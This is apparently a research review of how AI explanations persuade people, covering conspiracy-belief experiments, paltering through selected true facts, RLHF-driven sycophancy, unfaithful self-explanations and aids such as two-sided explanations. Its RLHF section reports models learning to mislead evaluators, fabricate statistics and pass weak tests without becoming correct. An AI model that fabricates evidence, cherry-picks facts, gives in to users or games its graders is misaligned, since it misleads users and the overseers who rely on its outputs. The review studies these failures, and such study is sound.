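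In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The number of checkable claims seemed to account for much of the AI's advantage, and it also predicted which humans were more persuasive. The analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counted the same as going from 10 to 20. This is again an association, and people who know more facts about a subject may also be better at arguing about it.

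The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, and their content must have mattered as well. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o made an average of 12.6 relevant, checkable claims per conversation when it was free to invent evidence and 12.0 when it had to be accurate. Requiring accuracy hardly changed the number of claims, but it made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, even in the conversations where it tried.

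The corrections also suggest, though less clearly, that evidence persuaded people more than coherence did. In the first experiment, after the AI had argued for a theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. If people had believed the story mainly because it fitted together, one might expect more of their belief to survive when individual facts were rebutted. But the researchers had also told participants that the AI had probably misled them, which gave them a reason to distrust everything it said, including the connections it made between facts.

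### Facts in a list and facts in an argument

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing facts with and without an argument. The study included 472 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. All held a conspiratorial view of the event. Some discussed it with a model meant to change their minds, some read a list of the facts then available, and some discussed an unrelated topic with a model.

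In the Trump study, the debunking conversation reduced people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the unrelated conversation did. In the Kirk study, the difference was 7.5 points. The debunking conversation also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, respectively, so the list reduced belief by only about 1 point more than the unrelated conversation.

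The conversation may have worked better than the list because it turned the facts into an argument, but the two also differed in other ways. The model could answer each person's own reasons, respond to objections, and bring in points that weren't on the list. There were also few useful facts to list, especially in the Trump study, since almost nothing was known about the gunman or his motives. The list may have failed because its facts weren't strong evidence against any particular theory.

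The model changed its approach when there were few facts to cite. The share of its sentences that used logic, facts or evidence was 9.7 percentage points lower in the Trump conversations than in those about older conspiracy theories. More of its sentences urged caution while so much was unknown, asked open questions or recommended credible sources, yet belief still fell.

*Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* also reports weaker conviction among believers after a chatbot prompted them to think about the uncertainties in their theory. This seems to conflict with the finding that persuasion fails without counterevidence. Perhaps a good question leads people to use evidence they already have, much as the chatbot did when it pointed out what the missing waste lorries implied. If so, an AI can change a belief without adding evidence or giving a more coherent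 explanation.

### Selected facts are evidence too

The strongest result for the coherence hypothesis is that a model limited to accurate arguments could still promote false theories. The selection of facts, rather than their arrangement, could explain this result, even though little false evidence remained. Selected facts are partial evidence, and a reader who takes them at face value can be misled even while ignoring the story.

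Suppose there are seven relevant facts about the plant. Three are each twice as probable if it is dumping waste as if it isn't, and the other four are each twice as probable if it isn't. Suppose also that they are independent of one another once it is settled whether the plant is dumping. The resident starts with a credence of 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. The chatbot mentions only the three facts that favour dumping, and the resident multiplies the odds:

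0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, so credence rises to 0.67

With all seven facts, the result would be:

0.25 × (2 × 2 × 2) × (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 0.125, so credence falls to 0.11

The resident has weighed each fact correctly and has not been swayed by how well the facts fit together as a story. The resident's mistake is treating the three facts as if nobody had selected them. If the chatbot would have found three such facts whether or not the plant was dumping, finding them is no evidence either way, and the resident's probability that the plant is dumping should stay at about 0.2.

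Paltering can therefore work by supplying a biased sample of evidence or by arranging true statements so that readers infer something none of them supports. For example, the cancelled contract suggests that the waste is now going into the river. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments can't separate the effect of selection from that of arrangement, because the model did both in the same conversation.

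People said the model gave them more new information when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one, with average ratings of 6.15 and 5.14 out of 10 in the first experiment. They also rated its arguments for a theory as slightly stronger. New information might persuade people because it seems like evidence, or because it surprises them and holds their attention.

Length varied across the experiments. The model without safeguards wrote about 820 words per conversation, the standard one about 1,250, and the models in the fourth experiment about 2,580. Effects were no larger in the second experiment than in the first, despite the extra length. They were mostly larger in the fourth, but that experiment also used newer models and different participants, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to length.

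### An experiment that would separate them

None of these experiments varies the evidence and the connections independently. The mock-jury experiment varied only the connections, by changing the order of the evidence, so it doesn't show how persuasive a story is when there is no evidence to organise.

A better test would cross the two. Every participant would first read the same claim and a few scattered facts, such as the sale, the dead fish and the resignation. They would then read one of four texts of equal length:

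- a neutral text, such as a history of the river
- new evidence in a random order with nothing to connect it, such as a water sample and a maintenance log
- a narrative linking the original facts, such as the story about dumping and bribery, with no new evidence
- the new evidence and a narrative linking everything

A fifth group would read no text. Half the claims would be true and half false, and participants would state how likely they think each claim is to be true before and after reading.

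To see what each hypothesis predicts, suppose that people start with a credence of 0.5 in every claim. Supporting evidence is usually easier to find for true claims, so let the new evidence have a likelihood ratio of 4 for true claims and 1.5 for false ones. Where people respond to a linking narrative, let it multiply their odds by 3, whether or not the claim is true. Each cell below gives the predicted credence in true claims, then in false ones.

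| What moves readers | Neutral text | Evidence only | Narrative only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.60 |
| Linking | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Evidence and linking, separately | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.92, 0.82 |
| Evidence, which linking helps them use | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.60 |
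| Any fluent text of this length | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 |

The narrative-only text is the clearest test of whether linking persuades people by itself. If credence rises after the narrative-only text but not after the neutral text, evidence can't be the whole explanation. The last row shows why the study needs the fifth group, which reads nothing. Its members would stay at 0.50 while everyone who read something moved to 0.60.

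In the fourth row, explanations play a more favourable role. Readers get only part of the value of the evidence from a list, and the narrative helps them see how the pieces bear on the claim. Comparing only the last two texts with the neutral one can't distinguish this from a pure response to evidence, so the evidence-only text is also needed.

Researchers could analyse the results in terms of log odds, where evidence that multiplies the odds adds a fixed amount:

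log odds = a + e × E + n × N + x × E × N

E is 1 if the text contains new evidence and 0 if not, and N is 1 if it contains the narrative and 0 if not. The effect of evidence is e, the effect of linking is n, and x is any extra effect of having both. The prediction in the first row of the table is that only e is above zero. In the second row, only n is above zero. In the third, e and n are, and in the fourth, e and x are. In the last row, e, n and x are all zero, and a is higher than in the group that read nothing.

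The first row also shows what readers ought to believe, given these likelihood ratios. In the third row, adding the narrative to the evidence would raise credence in false claims from 0.60 to 0.82 without justification. A small rise after the narrative alone could be reasonable if the narrative drew attention to co-explanation among the original facts. The researchers would need to choose original facts without much co-explanation, or estimate how large a rise the co-explanation justifies.

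It is hard to write a narrative that adds no apparent evidence. The bribe, for example, is a new claim, and a reader may take it as a report from someone who knows. The researchers could tell participants that the writer knew only the facts on the page. They could also use software like Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' to extract every checkable claim from each text and make sure that the narrative added none. Other readers could rate the texts for fluency and novelty beforehand, so that the four versions matched on those too.

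Readers of the evidence-only text may make up their own story from the list, as jurors do. Asking some readers how likely they think the conclusion is after each item might reduce this, since the story model described jurors less well when the jurors judged the evidence step by step.

The experiment would also have to be large. The confidence intervals in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first experiment imply that changes in belief had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, so the new experiment would need about 1,400 people per text, or 5,600 for the four texts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction between evidence and linking. Detecting a 6-point interaction would take about 350 per text. Having each person judge several claims would reduce these numbers, and would be sensible anyway, because with only a dozen or so claims the result could easily depend on which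 ones the researchers chose.

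## Does training push language models towards explanations that merely fit?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers. If those people favour explanations that connect all the details, training will make such explanations more common, whether or not evidence supports them. The chatbot may have given the resident a story about dumping and bribery because earlier raters liked answers of that kind.

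### From ratings to rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but often makes a poor assistant. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that comes training on preferences, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

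1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, without letting it move too far from where it started.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the most common kind of reward model assumes that

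P(a rater prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. In the ideal case, training then changes the probability of each answer to

P_new(y) = P_old(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives the resident the bribery story 40% of the time and otherwise replies that the three facts don't settle the question. If 65% of raters prefer the story, the odds that a rater prefers it are 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. With β at 3, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the story by 1.86 cubed, or about 6.4, so the model now gives it 81% of the time. If 65% of raters had preferred the cautious reply, the same training would have left the model giving the story only 9% of the time.

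Raters can only reward what they notice. A rater who had seen the inspector's retirement letter could give an answer a lower score for inventing the bribe, but a rater with only the resident's three facts cannot check the claim and may well prefer the answer that explains everything to the one that admits ignorance.

### More approval, but few more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes models better at tasks or only better at winning approval. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which option was right. In the other task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Each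 task had 250 questions with known answers.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

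| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

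The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Their errors also rose by much more than their approval did, which implies that training made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, so that evaluators rejected more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end up defending the other, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, the arguments were more coherent and their mistakes in causal reasoning were subtler. The invented evidence also became more convincing. When asked about open-access journals, one trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing. These are selected examples, so they can't show whether coherence or false evidence misled people more.

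When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the graders' limits caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the evaluators were short of time.

Two newer studies trained models to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for shifting beliefs made misaligned behaviour much more common, because the reward was the same however the model shifted them. Some of the resulting fabrication came from deception and some from ordinary error. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), supervised training on persuasive text increased the change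 in people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but a further round of preference training added nothing (−0.01). The researchers had not preregistered the study, but its result is a reason to doubt that every round of preference training makes a model more persuasive.

### Agreeing with the user

An explanation can also fit what the user already suspects. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to endorse a user's view even when that view is wrong. To test whether reward models encourage this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

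On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several new replies to each of those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of replies grew. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made agreement less common. The reward therefore favoured the truth on most questions, although a model was still more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

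Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

Preference training can't be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Even the base models shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger.

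When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. In one model family, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and then weakened with preference training, but in another it grew at every training stage. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered without giving any reasoning, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

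A chatbot with this habit might first tell the resident, correctly, that the facts don't settle the question, and then produce the bribery story as soon as the resident objects.

### Unfaithful explanations and unsupported ones

When a model explains its own answer, the explanation may also be wrong about where the answer came from. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models' explanations of themselves are often highly plausible, meaning that they seem convincing, but that their faithfulness, or how accurately they reflect the process behind the answer, is doubtful. A model writes the explanation the same way it writes any other text, without access to a record of how it reached the answer. Asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer.

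Faithfulness is hard to test. A common method removes the words an explanation cites and checks whether the model's answer changes. But a model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or keep it because it relies on something it learned in training. More direct evidence comes from *The Silent Judge* (2025), which gave models answers to judge and told them who had supposedly written each one, such as an expert or another AI. These labels influenced the verdicts, but the models rarely mentioned them in their stated reasons and usually praised the content instead.

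Unfaithfulness is a separate fault from weak evidence about the world. Suppose the chatbot says that the plant is dumping waste and cites a real solvent reading, but would have said the same without the reading because the resident's question assumed it. The explanation is unfaithful, but the reading is still evidence of dumping. A faithful explanation such as "I said yes because you seemed to suspect it" would contain no evidence of dumping, but the resident would at least know to ignore the verdict.

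*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared models' explanations with measured effects in the world, so its results concern support, not faithfulness. A model repeatedly adjusted either how a compiler prepared a program to run or the settings for training a neural network. Each time, it predicted why the change would help.

| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
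|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler trial, Claude Opus 4.5 made a program up to 1.3% faster. It had predicted fewer cache misses, which occur when data isn't in the processor's fast memory, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori suggests the tasks differed because compiler measurements show little about what happens inside a processor, so the model relied on standard advice from its training. With a neural network, it could see directly whether the network's training was going wrong.

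The resident's three facts are more like the compiler measurements, since they reveal little about what happens inside the plant. Chacón Sartori also argues that coherence hides these failures, but didn't measure coherence, instead assuming that every explanation was coherent because the model had to follow a fixed format. The two tasks differed in other ways, including how many settings the model could change.

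### Do automated graders prefer coherent text?

Because human ratings are expensive, developers often use another language model as the grader. This doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which model judges favoured longer answers, answers from their own family of models, and eloquent but less accurate answers. But in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that reasoned before giving a verdict resisted every bias tested, including the preference for length, better than models that didn't.

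A grader could also score coherence deliberately. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) built IBE-Eval, a program that does this. For questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers, they had GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models explain each answer in "if–then" steps. IBE-Eval then chose the answer whose explanation scored higher. The table shows how often each method picked the right answer, averaged over the three models and two sets of questions. Guessing would score 50%.

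| Basis for the choice | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the answer follows logically from the steps | 53% | 51–55% |
| Parsimony: fewer steps | 60% | 53–67% |
| Parsimony: fewer new concepts | 61% | 57–67% |
| Coherence: each "if" strongly implies its "then" | 60% | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty: less hedging | 62% | 56–70% |
| All of these features | 73% | 70–77% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 54% | 43–63% |
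| Human judges | 93% | 90–100% |

Consistency was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones because the models explained both equally consistently. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, an accuracy of 53% gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.53 / 0.47, or about 1.1. All the features together give 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, so the form of an explanation can be some evidence of whether it is true.

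Training could remove that information. The best single clue was that the models hedged more when explaining a wrong answer, and a model rewarded for sounding sure would learn to stop hedging. IBE-Eval also doesn't check facts, so it can give a high score to a tidy explanation built on a false claim. The human judges, who were the researchers themselves, could use their own knowledge of everyday causes.

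### How a theory grows over a conversation

The resident may return to the chatbot every week with a new observation, such as a lorry leaving at night or an unanswered letter to the owners. If the chatbot fits each one into the dumping theory, and would have done the same with a quiet night or a prompt reply, its explanations add no support for the theory. But a resident who counts each explanation as further confirmation will become steadily more confident.

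In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated conversations of this kind with users who reasoned perfectly but assumed that the chatbot was impartial. In each of 100 rounds, the user voiced an opinion and the chatbot replied. It had two relevant facts to draw on, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reported one at random, while a sycophantic one reported or invented whatever best supported the user's opinion. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became at least 99% confident in something false. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

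Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helped but didn't eliminate the problem. In this model, if the plant is clean, a randomly chosen fact will point towards dumping 40% of the time. A chatbot that can choose between two true facts will have at least one pointing towards dumping 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time. Each such fact multiplies the resident's odds of dumping by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so 12 more facts for dumping than against it would raise the resident's belief in dumping from 50% to 99%.

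Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it. For these users, a sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. The simulated users had no other source of information, so the model shows how a spiral can happen but not how often it does.

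In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. After each of the first two guesses, GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence. The table shows how many people found the rule and how their confidence in their guess, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed.

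| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Sequences that fitted the guess were true examples of the rule, but they couldn't show people that their guess was too narrow. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule, so flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons for the default chatbot's behaviour, but did not test them. It may have learned from ratings that people like agreement, or it may simply have continued the conversation in a way consistent with the user's guess.

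Ordinary chatbots don't always make people more certain of the answer they already lean towards. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot made people less certain of that answer, by 0.072 on the study's measure, while a sycophantic one made them more certain, by 0.120. The decrease with the ordinary chatbot fell to 0.052 and was no longer significant when the analysis controlled for stable differences between people.

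*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. The users had a strong but brief influence on what the chatbots wrote, while the chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting influence on the users. The largest influence over time was the chatbots' own earlier messages, which on average nearly tripled the odds that a chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

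We would expect this if a model keeps its replies consistent with a theory it has already accepted. But the analysis shows only that some messages helped predict later ones, and an outside event could have affected both. In addition, most participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so their conversations are not typical.

Longer exchanges can also go wrong in more ordinary settings, though less often. In the medical tests from *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to the user in about 2% to 3% of single exchanges and 6% to 9% of longer conversations. Citing fake sources made the models slightly more likely to give in in single exchanges but less likely in longer conversations, perhaps because the sources gave them something specific to question.

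### Training also rewards accuracy

Human raters can recognise many mistakes, and preference training makes those mistakes less common. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result, for instance by running code or verifying a proof. Current models make far fewer factual mistakes than the small ones Wen and colleagues trained.

A more accurate model can leave people better off even if its remaining mistakes are more convincing. Suppose an older model is right 60% of the time and people accept 45% of its wrong answers. They then accept a wrong answer to 18% of their questions. If a newer model is right 95% of the time and people accept 90% of its wrong answers, that figure falls to 4.5%.

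Training is harder to improve this way for questions like the resident's, because no program can check whether an inspector took a bribe. A better reward would have to depend on the evidence in the explanation.

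## What helps readers tell a supported explanation from a merely plausible one?

Until developers reward models for giving evidence, readers have to judge explanations for themselves. An aid helps them judge better only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If it raises both rates by ten percentage points, readers trust the model more but are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

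### The case for and the case against

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Vardhan Palod, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati compared five ways of presenting an AI's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow arguments in these subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for each mistake.

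Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
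| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative".

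The paper's figures don't support such a strong claim. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones. Reasoning traces widened it as much as two-sided explanations did, by raising acceptance of right answers nearly 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, although the paper says that traces and one-sided explanations increased it.

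The researchers ran statistical tests only between two-sided explanations and each of the other conditions. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). People also judged more answers correctly with two-sided explanations than with none (p = 0.032), but the fall in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% was not significant (p = 0.156), and neither was the rise in accepted right ones (p = 0.112). Even the overall gain in accuracy is uncertain, since it was 7.3 points in a simpler comparison in the same appendix, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

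The claim that one-sided explanations persuade without informing depends on comparing them with no explanation, and the researchers didn't test that comparison. Each group had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 3.8-point rise in accepted wrong answers has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. One-sided explanations might have done no harm in this study, or quite a lot.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share who corrected wrong advice barely changed, from 40.0% to 37.7%. The paper notes that this contrast is not evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, and the same caution applies to the wider gaps in the table.

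Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes most often for one-sided explanations (83.0%), even though a different model had written these afterwards, and least often for the reasoning traces themselves (56.5%). They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. But finding a trace helpful was a poor sign that it had helped them judge the answer, since they judged 55.8% of answers correctly in those cases, compared with 66.7% in the others.

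### Can the model explain the opposite equally well?

Two-sided explanations might work by showing readers how well the model can argue for the opposite. In one example from the study, the correct answer was the value of an integral. The case for it worked through the calculation, while the case against it listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, without identifying any in the working. A reader who couldn't solve the integral could still notice that difference.

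Readers can test an explanation by asking the model to argue the opposite, which it may fail to do well. Suppose a chatbot can build a good case against dumping 40% of the time if the plant is dumping waste and 90% of the time if it isn't. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1, or 6, and the resident's credence that the plant is dumping should rise from 0.2 to 0.6. If it succeeds, that credence should fall to 0.1. But if the chatbot can argue equally well against true and false claims, the resident learns nothing from the result.

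Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, studied how readers use the two sides. They had 80 people, in five groups of 16, each judge 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and made them deliberately hard to check. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations using Wikipedia passages that a search program had found. Its one-sided explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time, compared with 59.5% without the passages. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

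| Shown with the claim | When the one-sided explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

People who read two-sided explanations most often said they relied on which side was stronger (41.8% of the reasons they gave). In another 26.9% of reasons, they said both sides pointed to the same answer. For example, the case for a false claim about "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane* called the claim true but included the fact that there was more than one sled. Sometimes the model didn't follow its instructions and argued for the other side. These failures gave readers useful clues, but a current model would probably produce fewer of them.

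Other times, the model made up a fact to support its argument. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The model repeated this ranking when arguing for the claim, but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Readers couldn't tell from the text which ranking was right, but they could see that it was the fact to look up.

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read it scored 35%, compared with 56% for those who read the two-sided version and 49% for those who saw only the claim. The two-sided version also left out the model's overall verdict. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from removing bad advice.

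### The cost of hearing both sides

Two-sided explanations also made people less accurate when the AI was right, with a fall from 87% to 73% in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Which kind of explanation is better overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If p is that share, the two kinds lead to equal accuracy when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.6. If the AI is right more than 60% of the time, people do better with one-sided explanations. The same calculation with Palod and colleagues' figures gives about 64%.

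A larger experiment suggests the same conclusion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions they questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers, and in others they questioned a single copy that argued for the right answer about half the time.

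Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser ended with a right answer changed to a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Debate also improved calibration, the match between people's confidence and how often they were right. The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for the single adviser. The single adviser's score was worse than the 0.25 that people would get by saying 50% every time.

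However, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and about 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have ended up right more often than they did with the debate.

These break-even points are rough because people may treat a more reliable model differently, but they suggest that two-sided explanations are most useful on questions that models often get wrong. Those may well include questions about a river when the model has three facts about it, but usually not questions about basic chemistry.

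On settled questions, two-sided explanations risk false balance, making the evidence look evenly divided when it isn't. Suppose a reader is 95% confident that a vaccine doesn't cause a certain disease, and asks a model for both sides. If the model would write two equally good essays whatever the truth, the essays have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader should stay 95% confident. Dropping to 50% would mean treating the number of essays as evidence. In the same way, good stories about both dumping and drought should leave the resident's probability at 0.2.

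None of these experiments was designed to measure false balance, but some of their results are consistent with it. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, people abandoned 13.1% of the right answers they had initially held with at least 70% confidence, though they abandoned 26.7% with a single adviser. When Palod and colleagues' participants said they already knew how to solve a problem, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation and 61.5% with a two-sided one. That comparison covers only some of the answers, and the researchers didn't test it.

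Readers also have to look at both sides. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate whether four individuals earned more than the median income. One group could press buttons to see a simple statistical model's reasons for and against. Their estimates were not significantly better, and they engaged little with the reasons. An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence by default and found an improvement.

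### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources helped readers more than explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose results without links appeared earlier. Some answers from their fictional assistant came with three links to web pages. The table shows how often people agreed with the assistant.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
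| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links cancelled most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, so most people benefited little from the linked pages. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Links also raised people's confidence when the assistant was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. All the links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but fake or irrelevant ones could do harm.

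Contradictions also helped readers. Kim and colleagues found that agreement dropped when an explanation contradicted itself. Si and colleagues found that people who saw through a wrong one-sided explanation most often cited a contradiction in it (40.7%). Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, but this wouldn't catch a consistent explanation based on an invented fact.

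Putting the evidence next to the explanation may work better than links. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people checked claims with two documents on the same screen, and overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source. They used the documents less when they also had a prose explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reported using explanations somewhat more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), so they may have noticed some of the bad explanations.

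Evidence helps readers less when they also have a misleading summary of it. When Si and colleagues' explanations were wrong, people who had both the passages and an explanation scored 43%, compared with 54% for people with only the passages. The groups were small, but there was no sign that the explanations helped. They did save time, as people took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

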